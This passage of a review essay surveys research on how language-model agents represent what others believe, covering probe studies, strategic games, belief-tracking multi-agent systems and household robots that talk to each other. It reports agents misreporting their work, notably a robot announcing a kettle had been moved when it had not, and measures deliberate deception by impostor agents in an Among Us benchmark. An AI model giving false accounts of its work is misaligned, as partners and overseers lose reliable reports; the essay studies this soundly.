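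This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the account predicted a specific wrong answer that would otherwise be hard to explain. A similar experiment supports the earlier stages. When the researchers swapped what the model had stored at the two drinks in layers 33 to 38, its answer switched to the other drink.

If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, no drink carries the tags for both Bob and the cup, and the right answer is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another tag at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses it to fetch information about the person being watched. To show this, they copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which he can't. Copying the activations at the visibility sentence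 changed "unknown" to the drink only in layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer did so only after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when they copied both, as expected if the model was matching one against the other there. They are less sure what the model fetches. It is probably the observed character's tag, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

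The experiments cover only stories that the models answered correctly, so they show how models track beliefs, not why they fail to. The prompt also stated the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or watching. No character in these stories has an outdated belief, because each container is filled only once. Bob doesn't know what the cup contains, just as Kailey in FANToM doesn't know the dog's breed. However, Prakash and colleagues did find the same mechanism on BigToM, where things change without a character's knowledge.

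### Beliefs and actions in strategic games

The models in these studies read about other people's beliefs. A player in a game has to form its own and act on them. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what such a player's activations encode, what it says and what it does. They used three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) and three kinds of game:

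- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round, and the prompt lists the payoffs. The opponent plays each letter with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one secret card from a deck of 20 and bet over three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in.

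The researchers trained linear probes to predict the hidden facts from the model's activations just before it chose its action. Separately, they asked the model to state the same facts. They compared the probes' predictions with the model's answers on 800 matrix games, 400 poker hands and 230 games of The Chameleon. The probes were more accurate for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

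This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of games labelled with the right answers, while the model had to answer without such training. The probes might also have computed the hidden facts instead of reading them from the model's activations. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type and on the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), so the model must have done some of the computation for these. The predictor came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves.

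#### How well beliefs follow the evidence

A belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with the Bayesian coherence coefficient. Let z and z′ be two possibilities, such as two types of opponent, and let bₜ(z) be the probability that the model gives to z after round t. The observed update is the change in the log odds:

Δₜ = log[bₜ(z) / bₜ(z′)] − log[bₜ₋₁(z) / bₜ₋₁(z′)]

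By Bayes' rule, this should equal the log of how much better z predicted the new observation oₜ than z′ did:

Λₜ = log[P(oₜ | z) / P(oₜ | z′)]

The coefficient for round t is the correlation between Δₜ and Λₜ across all games. It is 1 if the updates are exactly proportional to the correct ones and 0 if they are unrelated.

One of the prompts describes an opponent who plays A with probability 0.28 if it is the first type and 0.63 if it is the second. Each time the opponent plays A, a player should multiply the odds that it is the first type by 0.28/0.63, or 4/9. A player who thought the two types equally likely should now give the first type a probability of 0.31. The correct factor is the same in round 20 as in round 1 because it depends only on the new move.

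The models' beliefs started out fairly coherent and then drifted. The table gives the results for beliefs that the probes read from activations:

| Game | Hidden fact | Games played | When coherence fell below half its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix games | Opponent's type | 800 | By round 10 |
| Kuhn poker | Opponent's card | 2,000 | By turn 3 |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | 1,168 | By turn 3 |

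A correlation doesn't show whether the updates are the right size, so the researchers also fitted a line relating the observed updates to the correct ones. In the matrix games, Llama's slope began near 1 and later fell below it, so its updates still went in the right direction but were too small. With a slope of 0.5, the player in the example would end up at 0.40 instead of 0.31.

Part of the decline could come from the probes, since an update is the difference between two probe readings and errors in either reading weaken the correlation. But coherence also fell for the models' stated beliefs, which involve no trained probe. In the poker and Chameleon games, the "correct" update is an estimate that the researchers took from the language model's own probabilities for each bet or clue.

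These opponents never changed type, so the models' beliefs about them could be wrong but not outdated. But Sobotka and colleagues warn that underreaction could lead a model to persist with an outdated hypothesis. Such a model would be slow to revise its beliefs about a partner that changed its habits late in a long collaboration. They also found that Llama's activations encoded the opponent's first and most recent moves more accessibly than those in the middle.

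#### Whether the models act on their beliefs

To compare beliefs with actions, the researchers calculated the best action given the belief the probe had decoded. Across 1,000 matrix games, this action would have produced a higher payoff than the model's own play about 95% of the time. Llama closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

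The 95% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a player that gives any probability to the worse action must on average do worse than one that always picks the better one, though the conclusion was the same when only each model's most likely action was counted. It is also unclear how much of the shortfall is due to beliefs. The payoffs were random, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the worse action in those games has failed to compare its own four payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would have helped. The models also had a strong bias towards the letter A. Finally, the comparison used the belief about the opponent's strategy, which a simple predictor could get almost as well from the prompt.

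Other experiments tested more directly whether the models used the beliefs that the probes decoded. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, play moved closer to what would suit that belief in around 70% of matrix games, where chance is 50%. In poker, the same intervention on gpt-oss worked about as often as chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently earn them more points. Good play also didn't prove that a model held an accurate belief, since the larger models picked the best action most often in a condition where the probe had great trouble identifying the opponent's type.

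Sobotka and colleagues accept that their probes may not capture what drives the models' choices. They reply that the models had the information in an easily usable form, and that the gap they set out to measure is the failure to use it. That is reasonable, but it makes "belief" mean information that is available to the model, which is weaker than what most people mean by the word. The three open models also had to answer with only an action, without reasoning first. Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reopened in games with three.

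### Asking agents for their beliefs during play

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer for their leading models, but researchers can ask any model what it believes. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) did this on a large scale with AmongUs-X, a text version of the party game Among Us. The benchmark covers more than 8,700 games and 21 models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two hidden impostors kill them. Each player sees only the room it is in. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and then vote on whom to eject.

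Before and after each discussion, the benchmark asks every agent how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor. An agent's error is the average squared distance between these probabilities and the truth:

Cᵢ = [1 / (n − 1)] · Σⱼ (bᵢ(j) − yⱼ)²

Here n is the number of players, bᵢ(j) is agent i's probability that player j is an impostor, and yⱼ is 1 if j is an impostor and 0 otherwise. In a game with five players and one impostor, a crewmate who assigns each other player a 0.25 probability of being the impostor has an error of 0.19. If the crewmate instead assigns 0.7 to the impostor and 0.1 to each of the other three, the error is 0.03.

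Asking for beliefs both before and after a discussion also shows what the discussion changed. Mirakhor scores an impostor's deception by how far the crewmates' average suspicion of it falls during a meeting. When models played against copies of themselves, this score was negative for all 21 models, meaning that impostors left meetings under more suspicion than before. They still won some games, mostly by surviving. In games between different models, impostors' win-based ratings correlated at 0.22 with their deception scores and 0.47 with their survival scores. Crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with the accuracy of their beliefs.

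The agents' stated beliefs were well calibrated overall, meaning that the probabilities they gave roughly matched how often they were right. But the agents had help from the software, which checks claims about a player's location against the game's records and can tell listeners that it has detected a lie. This probably improves the crewmates' beliefs and may help explain why the impostors' talk backfired. Roles stay fixed for the whole game, so a belief about who the impostor is can't go out of date.

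Asking an agent what it believes might change how it plays. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), a study of the game Werewolf, avoids this by asking about points in a game only after it has ended. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) questions agents privately during group discussions and keeps their answers out of the chat. The researchers could reconstruct each agent's exact input from the logs, so they could later ask the same question in different words. Because an agent may just repeat what everyone else is saying, they asked separately for its own answer and for the group's conclusion. In another variant, they hid which messages the agent had written.

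The answer may also have little to do with what the agent does next. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a 2026 study of agents that act in simulated physical environments, asks a yes-or-no question about an object after an observation and compares the answer with the agent's next written thought. When that thought implied "no", the earlier answer had also been "no" 96.0% of the time. This shows that the agent is consistent in what it writes, but the same model wrote both the answer and the thought, so they could agree and still both differ from what guides its actions. *TriEx* (2026) studies poker agents that keep explicit beliefs about their opponents. Altering those beliefs changed the agents' decisions, so the agents were using at least some of what they had recorded.

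### Probing an agent's own outdated belief

None of these probe studies tests an agent whose own view of a live partner has gone out of date. Mistral and Llama read stories that stated all the facts. The players that Sobotka and colleagues studied faced opponents, but the hidden facts stayed the same throughout each game. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer because it probes an agent's beliefs as it acts, and the facts in question change. They are where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, so they concern the agent and its surroundings, not a teammate.

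Such a test would need new training labels for the probes as well as a partner who changes its plan. Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes to predict the truth, and defined a belief as the best estimate of the truth that a linear probe could find. If a partner has moved without the agent seeing it, the agent's activations don't contain the truth. The probe would then give a wrong reading, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the agent held an outdated belief or the probe had failed. The new labels would have to record what the agent last had reason to believe, as the labels for Noor did, and include enough cases where this differs from the facts.

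## Teams that keep a written record of what teammates know

Researchers can read an agent's beliefs without a probe if the agent writes them down as it works. The agent can also consult this record, so if it noted that Charlie left the room before something changed, it can look that up even after it no longer remembers Charlie leaving.

### A belief text that each agent rewrites

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie search five connected rooms for five bombs. Each bomb has a sequence of one to three colours, and the team defuses it by applying wire cutters of those colours in that order. Each agent carries cutters in only two of the three colours. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points per step of a defused bomb, up to 90 in total.

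In each round, an agent sees what is in its own room, where its teammates are, and any messages they have sent. It doesn't learn what they did or found unless they tell it. The researchers kept only the rules and the last two rounds in its context.

To make up for this, some agents kept a belief text, a short description of the game that they rewrote after each observation. It included the location and colour sequence of each bomb, how the rooms connect, where teammates were and which cutters they carried. The researchers supplied a first version to show the format, but no rules for updating it. When Alpha inspects a bomb and finds that its sequence is red, it changes the bomb's entry from "unknown" to "red", and the entry stays that way until Alpha rewrites it.

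Each time an agent acted, the researchers also asked it a question about its own knowledge ("Do you know the current contents of room 5?"), a teammate's knowledge, or whether a teammate was aware of what the agent knew. Annotators who could see the whole game decided the right answers based on whether the teammate was in the room at the time, had been there before, or had heard about it in a message.

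In one game, Alpha entered Room 5, which Charlie had earlier left for Room 6. When asked whether Charlie knew the room's current contents, GPT-4 said no, because Charlie knew only what had been there during the earlier visit. GPT-3.5 overlooked that visit, which may have left Charlie with an outdated belief about the room.

| Team | Score | Rounds needed | Right about own knowledge | Right about a teammate's knowledge | Right about a teammate's view of its knowledge |
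|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30.0 (unfinished) | 79.0% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 with belief text | 90 | 12.3 | 97.2% | 80.1% | 69.4% |

With the belief text, GPT-4 finished in less than half as many rounds as without it and tried about half as many invalid actions. It was almost as fast as agents trained on the game for 45 million steps, which needed 11 rounds. A central planner with perfect information needed six.

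The belief text covered teammates' locations and cutters but not what they knew. Li and colleagues acknowledge this omission and suggest adding that information. Accuracy about teammates' knowledge still rose by 20 percentage points, probably because an agent that keeps track of the facts can more easily work out who has seen them. The comparison is loose, because each condition had only three games and the two GPT-4 teams answered different questions, based on their own actions. Some of the benefit also came from making up for the agents' two-round memory. Newer models don't need that help, but a summary of the current state can still be useful to them, as it was with the long warehouse and software logs.

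Agents with the belief text still misjudged what their own messages had led others to think. In one game, Alpha announced that it was moving to Room 8, which it couldn't reach from where it was. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. Alpha didn't know what was in the room. Charlie might have assumed from the message that it did, but could also see that Alpha had never arrived. GPT-4, playing Alpha with the belief text, answered that Charlie might expect Alpha to learn the contents eventually, and missed that its move had failed.

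### A separate record of the partner's beliefs

Wang and colleagues added the missing part in CoBel-World, a system for agents that fetch and carry objects in simulated homes. Each agent records what it believes about the world and, separately, what it thinks its partner believes. Both records use a fixed notation:

State: s = ⟨entity, relation, entity⟩ or ⟨entity, property, value⟩

Zero-order belief: b⁰ = nᵢ BEL s

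First-order belief: b¹ = nᵢ BEL (nⱼ BEL s)

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are agents and BEL means "believes". For example, Alice BEL (Bob BEL ⟨office, EXPLORED, part⟩) means that Alice believes that Bob believes the office is partly explored. The notation cannot record when an agent formed a belief.

Before they start, the agents agree on which kinds of belief to record. Alice reads the task description and proposes patterns such as "an agent believes that an object is in a room". Bob checks these for missing relations, repetitions and formatting errors, and Alice revises the list. The final list covers where objects and agents are, who is holding what, what each container holds and how much of each room the agents have explored.

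During the task, each agent prompts a language model to do the following:

1. **Update.** It extracts facts about the world from what it sees and from messages. It then rereads the messages from its partner's point of view and records what the partner must have learned from them.
2. **Predict.** It works out where the remaining objects might be and plans its own next actions. It then does the same from its partner's position and writes down three plans the partner might follow.
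3. **Compare.** It checks whether the plans conflict, for example because both agents mean to search the living room, and whether one agent lacks information that matters. The prompt tells it to tolerate small differences.
4. **Send a message or act.** If it expects a serious problem, it tells its partner its plan and whatever the partner doesn't know. Otherwise it carries on with the task.

The first step has a gap because only messages can update the record of the partner's beliefs. In the earlier example, someone moved the apple after Bob had told Alice it was in the bedroom. If Alice watches Bob go back and find it gone, her record will still say he believes it is there until one of them mentions the change. The prediction step is unlikely to fix this, since its prompt covers where undelivered objects might be and what Bob might do, but not whether he has learned anything new. The update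 prompt also doesn't specify which belief to keep when two messages disagree.

Wang and colleagues compared CoBel-World with two earlier systems. CoELA writes a message from a template before each plan, and CaPo holds a discussion of several rounds whenever certain events occur. These are the results with GPT-4o, where tokens are the word fragments that make up a model's text:

| Task | Measure | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
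|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying objects to a bed | Objects delivered | 80.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| | Tokens in messages | 2,512 | 4,433 | 901 |
| Household chores, full list of objects in the room | Steps needed | 60.5 | 59.9 | 52.3 |
| | Tokens in messages | 993 | 11,324 | 314 |
| Household chores, camera view | Steps needed | 99.0 | 98.7 | 71.3 |
| | Tokens in messages | 931 | 7,099 | 290 |

CoBel-World's agents therefore communicated much less and still finished sooner. But the token counts cover only the messages. Each agent also generates text to update its records, predict plans and compare them, so CoBel-World could use more computation in total than CoELA.

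The notation contributed little. On the chores with full object lists, agents that recorded their beliefs in ordinary sentences needed 55 steps, compared with 52 for agents that used the notation. Agents without the cycle of updating, predicting and comparing needed 68, which is worse than CoELA. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the agents used their beliefs. This test removed several steps at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from tracking the partner's beliefs.

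### Four failures from the logs

Wang and colleagues also published one log for each of four kinds of failure, all of which they attribute to hallucination. The logs don't show how common each kind is, but they help distinguish cases where an agent held a wrong belief from cases where it used a correct belief badly.

In the first log, Alice told Bob that she had explored part of the office and planned to finish exploring it and carry objects to the bed. When the system updated Bob's beliefs, it recorded that he believed Alice thought the bed was in the office, though she had never said so. This belief was false from the start, so Bob could have found the error by rereading her message.

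In another log, Bob predicted that his partner, Alice, would go to the kitchen because food is usually found there. Wang and colleagues count this prediction as wrong because the simulator places objects at random. But elsewhere they describe the placements as realistic, which would make the guess reasonable. The prediction might have been good even if the food was somewhere else, since Alice runs on the same kind of model and could easily have made the same assumption.

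In the third case, an agent fails to act on a belief. Alice noted in her reasoning that she had last seen Bob in the office, which nobody had finished exploring. She then chose to go there herself, duplicating his work. A more accurate record would not have helped, because she already had the relevant fact but took it as a reason to go rather than to leave the room to Bob. The log's account holds only if Bob was still there. If he had left, her belief was outdated and her choice may have been sensible.

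In the last log, Bob sent a message saying he would put a loaf of bread into an orange. A partner that trusted this message would have added an impossible plan to its beliefs about what Bob was doing.

### Noticing that a partner has switched jobs

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesBeliefAgent, an agent designed to avoid Alice's mistake of duplicating her partner's work despite knowing where the partner is. The agent plays a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks can't talk, so the agent has to infer from its partner's moves which job the partner is doing, such as cooking rice, washing plates or assembling burritos. A language model chooses the agent's own jobs, each of which takes many steps, and a simple program carries them out.

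Instead of sentences, the agent keeps a probability b(ψ) for each job ψ that its partner might be doing:

b(ψ) ∝ b₀(ψ) · ∏ₗ π(aₗ | ψ)

Here b₀(ψ) is the starting probability, and π(aₗ | ψ) is the chance that a cook doing job ψ would make the move aₗ. The agent estimates this chance from how its own program would behave when doing that job. The formula repeats the correction step of a Bayesian filter for each new move, but has no prediction step. The agent assumes that its partner sticks to one job throughout a stretch of at most ten steps. When the partner visibly finishes a job, the agent resets its probabilities to b₀, which it calculates from how often the partner has completed each job so far.

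Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to washing plates and 0.2 to cooking rice. Its partner then turns towards the rice, a move with probability 0.03 for someone washing plates and 0.6 for someone cooking rice. The new probability of washing plates is

0.8 × 0.03 / (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.17.

The agent now has the right belief, but it may be halfway through a job it chose under the old one, so it also tests whether the partner's recent moves had a combined probability below 0.04 under the old estimate. If they did, the agent drops its job and asks the language model for a new one, as long as the old estimate was at least 0.65, had stayed the same for three updates and hadn't led to another interruption in the last six steps. The agent must run this test before updating, because the move would look likely under the new estimate and the test would miss the contradiction.

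These conditions prevent the agent from reacting to every stray move, but if a few mildly odd moves gradually reduce its confidence to below 0.65, the agent won't interrupt itself and will continue until its current job ends. The starting probabilities also don't decay during a game. If there are six possible jobs and the partner has washed plates 20 times and done nothing else, the agent starts each new stretch with a probability of 21/26, or 0.81, for washing plates, even if the partner has just lost interest in it. A few clear moves can still overturn this.

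Goel and colleagues paired BayesBeliefAgent with 12 partners it had never met and compared it with ProAgent, a language model planner that predicts its partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt its own job when the partner changes course. In an open kitchen, both identified the partner's job correctly almost equally often (79% and 78%). But when they were right, ProAgent still chose or continued an unsuitable job 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. The same gap between predicting a partner and adapting to one appeared in rock, paper, scissors. The measure is somewhat crude because a fixed list determines which jobs suit each other, so preparing meat while the partner does the same always counts as a mistake, even if the kitchen is short of meat.

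The researchers also tested whether it is enough to write the belief down for the language model. These are the average rewards in the open kitchen with partners that varied in how much they liked plating and washing up:

| Use of the belief | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1,080 |
| Written into the prompt | 1,190 |
| Used to interrupt the agent's job, but not shown to the model | 1,405 |
| Both | 1,533 |

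Here the interruptions helped about three times as much as the written belief. But rewards varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 400, and adding interruptions to the written belief reliably increased the reward in only two of seven settings, though it reliably reduced unsuitable choices in five. An agent that asked the language model for a new plan every ten steps earned nearly as much (1,490), but with 43 interruptions per game instead of two. The main practical benefit may therefore be fewer calls to the model. Agents trained specifically for this kitchen still earned more in most settings, and every language model agent did very badly in a layout where the cooks depended on each other for each dish.

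### What makes an agent drop an old belief

BayesBeliefAgent always has its partner in view, but *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) uses a similar method in a divided kitchen where each cook's view may be limited to its own side and the counter between them. The agent keeps probabilities for who is doing which task and what is on the hidden side, and updates them from messages and from what appears on or disappears from the counter. In a small test with six runs per condition, messages sped up the work when the agents couldn't see each other's side, but made little difference when they could.

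Suppose a teammate says that it will do one task and then switches to another. The four systems would respond differently depending on how the news arrives:

| System | The teammate reports the switch | The agent sees the switch | The agent neither sees nor hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief text, Li and colleagues | It can rewrite the text | It can rewrite the text | The game still reports where the teammate is, but not what it does or finds there |
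| CoBel-World, Wang and colleagues | It can update both records | It can update its record of the world, but not its record of what the teammate believes | Both records stay the same, though it may guess a new plan |
| BayesBeliefAgent, Goel and colleagues | The cooks can't send messages | It shifts its probabilities and may drop its own job | This can't happen, because the partner is always in view |
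| Divided kitchen, Groholski and colleagues | It shifts its probabilities | It shifts its probabilities | The lack of visible change leaves its beliefs about the hidden side as they were |

The last column shows the hardest case. In the earlier example, the chance that a teammate last seen in the kitchen was still there fell simply because time had passed. None of the systems that can lose sight of a teammate has a rule that weakens beliefs over time, so an old belief stays at full strength until evidence arrives.

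An agent could ask for that evidence, but it needs a reason to. In the divided kitchen, an agent speaks when its uncertainty about who is doing what reaches 70% of the maximum. If there are two possible ways to divide the work, it stays silent when it is more than about 81% sure of one of them. An agent that is 90% sure of an outdated arrangement therefore says nothing, because its uncertainty measures how evenly its belief is split between the options and doesn't depend on whether the arrangement is still in use.

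### When modelling a teammate doesn't help

Adding more belief records doesn't reliably improve a team. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents supply a simulated city with food, medicine and security. Depending on the version, the agents wrote down what they expected the others to do, their own beliefs about the city, both or neither. GPT-4o did well in every version. GPT-3.5 improved when it wrote both, but Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only predicted its teammates and got worse when it also recorded its own beliefs. Weaker models often predicted wrongly and coordinated worse as a result. The differences between versions are only suggestive, because the study included no formal significance tests and all five models are now old.

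A logic program checked the agents' own beliefs for contradictions, but such a check can easily miss an outdated belief. Each district uses 10 units of medicine per turn. If an agent saw 40 units and nobody has delivered more, only 10 remain three turns later, but the old figure may still be consistent with everything else the agent has written.

Larger and more recent tests raise doubts about having agents predict what their partners will do. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, ran pairs of agents on 1,000 simulated household tasks with four different models. When each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The agents mentioned their partners much more often in their reasoning but finished fewer tasks. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect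 that the agents committed too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch a plate may treat the plate as dealt with, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches it. Letting agents see what a partner in the same room was doing worked better and reduced wasted effort for every model. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of unnecessary work fell from 38.2% to 28.1%.

This seems to conflict with CoBel-World's results, where removing the step that included prediction made the agents much slower. One possible explanation is that CoBel-World's agents could message a partner when they predicted a clash, which gave the partner a chance to correct them. The agents in the larger study couldn't tell each other their plans, so they couldn't correct a partner's wrong guess before the partner acted on it.

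Predictions can also fail because agents reason about each other to different depths. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* reports that this mismatch can make agents think too little or too much about each other and coordinate worse. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue that language is part of the problem, because an agent that describes its partner in words tends to settle on one guess. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to represent its partner's likely thoughts as ten lists of numbers and to use these instead of a written description. In Overcooked, the model's average score was 94.7 without any help, 96.4 when the prompt asked it to reason about its partner, 106.7 with the lists of numbers, and 117.7 when it was given the partner's real intention and next action.

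A written record can hold more than one guess. CoBel-World writes down three possible plans, and BayesBeliefAgent assigns a probability to every job. In this test, the lists of numbers helped more than the written reasoning, but people can't read them directly, so checking whether a belief stored this way is out of date would again require something like a probe.

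## Household robots that tell each other what they have seen

CoBel-World's agents needed few messages, but the published logs don't show how many of those messages were true. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür checked this for pairs of simulated household robots by comparing the things the robots mentioned during chores with what each had seen. Robots that talked to each other almost never duplicated each other's actions, but they finished fewer tasks than robots that didn't talk. By the researchers' count, neither robot had seen most of the things the pair mentioned.

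### Two robots with separate maps

The chores come from *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark by Chang, Chhablani and colleagues. A typical task is to put an apple on the kitchen counter and a book on a shelf. A program breaks each task into conditions, such as the book being on the shelf, and checks whether the pair of robots meets them in the right order. The pair succeeds if it meets them all.

Agents that can't talk to each other could gain a lot from dialogue. In tests by Chang and colleagues, two such agents succeeded as often as a single agent (73% of the time) but took 3,295 steps, compared with 2,519 for the single agent. The two agents often repeated each other's work. Pairs of people, by contrast, were faster than one person.

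Dongre and Hakkani-Tür paired a four-legged robot with a humanoid. Both can explore, open cupboards and carry things, but only the humanoid can clean things, fill them, pour from them or switch them on. They start in different rooms, and each has its own map, a tree running from house to rooms to furniture to objects, which grows as the robot explores. Before each action, a language model reads the robot's map as text, along with the robot's past thoughts, actions and messages. In the original benchmark, anything either agent saw or did updated the map, so messages matter much more when each robot has its own.

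The researchers compared two ways of talking. On the costed channel, sending a message takes a turn in which the robot could have acted. On the free channel, the robot can attach a message to any action. Each task ends after at most 10,000 simulator steps. (A poster by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür gives the limit as 2,000, but one of their published episodes ran for 6,869.)

### Measuring how well two maps agree

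Let Vᵢ be the set of things (rooms, furniture or objects) that robot i has seen so far, and let μ(m) be the set of things that message m mentions. Robot i's belief set, Bᵢ, contains everything in Vᵢ plus everything its partner has mentioned to it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define five measures from these sets.

Observation convergence is the overlap between what the two robots have seen:

OC = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

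Belief convergence is the same overlap for the belief sets:

BC = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|

The alignment gap is what talking adds to the overlap:

Δ = BC − OC

Information novelty is the share of a message's mentions that the sender s has seen and the receiver r has not:

IN(m) = |μ(m) ∩ (Vₛ \ Vᵣ)| / |μ(m)|

Belief-sensitive messaging compares that share with the share of such things in everything the sender has seen. It is positive if the sender favours news over what both already know. For a single message:

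BSM = IN(m) − |Vₛ \ Vᵣ| / |Vₛ|

Suppose the task is to set out an apple, a bowl, a spoon and a napkin. The robot has seen the kitchen, the table, the apple and a cup, and the humanoid has seen the kitchen, the table and a lamp. Of these five things, they have both seen only the kitchen and the table, so OC is 0.4. The robot then sends the message "I've found the apple. We still need the bowl, the spoon and the napkin."

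The humanoid's belief set now has seven members and the robot's still has four. The two sets share three of their eight distinct members, so BC is 0.375 and the alignment gap is −0.025. Only the apple was new information from the sender's own observations, so IN is 0.25. Half of what the robot had seen was new to the humanoid, so BSM is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

The message was sensible, but it lowered the overlap because a mention goes into the receiver's belief set and not the sender's. If the humanoid now replies that it will look for the bowl, the spoon and the napkin, those three go into the sender's set as well. The robots then share six of eight entries, and the gap rises to +0.35, although nobody has found any of the three objects. Belief convergence therefore measures whether the robots have heard of the same things, and it would also be high if they had convinced each other that a nonexistent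 bowl was real.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also calculate the gap excluding mentions of things neither robot had seen. In the example, the gap is then 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, both before and after the reply.

### Less duplicated work, fewer finished tasks

Their main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic first released in June 2024 and is now far behind the best models. They counted a conflict whenever both robots chose the same new action on the same target at the same moment.

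| Channel | Success rate | Share of conditions met | Conflict rate | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Costed, with encouragement to talk | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Free, with encouragement to talk | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.2 |

On the costed channel, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points, but the share of conditions met fell by only 4 points. The robots did nearly as much of the work but more often stopped before finishing. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found a pattern in the logs that would produce this result. One robot announces that a phase is complete, the other confirms it, and both stop. On the same tasks, robots that couldn't talk kept going and finished.

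Duplicated work may also have protected the silent pairs. Two robots that each attempt the whole task waste effort, but if one fails to find the book, the other might still find it. Once they divide the work, each depends on the other to do its part. This dependence may also have hurt the household agents that did worse when they had to predict their partner's next action. In the CooperBench benchmark, messages between pairs of coding agents similarly reduce conflicts without raising success.

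The conflict rates probably exaggerate the change. They cover only the moments when both robots choose at once. Robots doing the same thing tend to finish together and then choose together again, so they contribute more of these moments than robots doing different things, which fall out of step. A robot that uses its turn to send a message also can't copy its partner's movement at that moment.

The sample is small. The paper gives 80 tasks for this comparison, but all five success rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51, and none does out of 80. If there were 51 tasks, costed dialogue reduced the successes from 36 to 27. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate fell by 37 points and Mistral Large's by 5. The study had 100 tasks, so Mistral's drop was at most five tasks. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report p-values below 0.01 for all three models, but even five changed outcomes would all go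 in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

Letting pairs send messages without using up turns didn't restore success, which suggests that lost turns were not the main problem. Pairs sent only about four messages per task even when messages did use up turns. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for the channel that used no turns also presented messaging more prominently.

### A pineapple and a kettle

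Dongre and Hakkani-Tür print messages from two tasks, one in which dialogue helped and one in which it ruined the result.

In the first, the pair had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Without dialogue, the robots met a third of the conditions. With the costed channel, the four-legged robot offered to place the pineapple first and asked the humanoid to wait for word before starting the second phase, and the humanoid agreed. The four-legged robot put the pineapple on a counter and sent the exact command for placing the food beside it, including the counter's name in the simulator. The pair met every condition.

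Even here, one message was probably premature. The robot announced that the food was in place three steps after asking the humanoid to put it there, although carrying things usually takes hundreds of steps. The robot seems to have reported what it expected to happen, but the pair still finished the job.

The second task was to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, one after the other, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the four-legged robot announced on the free channel that the kettle was already in the entryway, though the robot had not moved it. The humanoid, meanwhile, accurately reported that it couldn't find the kettle in the kitchen. It would expect this if the four-legged robot had taken the kettle away, so its observation gave it no reason to doubt the claim, and it confirmed that the first phase was complete.

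At the second step, the robot said that it couldn't move the kettle because it didn't know where it was. This contradicted its first message and should have exposed the mistake. Instead, the humanoid told the robot that the kettle had already been moved, and the robot accepted this account of its own actions. The two then agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, which they couldn't find. Hundreds of steps later, the humanoid reported collecting the kettle from the entryway and placing it on a chair. The pair ran out of time without meeting any of the conditions, whereas the silent pair had met 83% of them.

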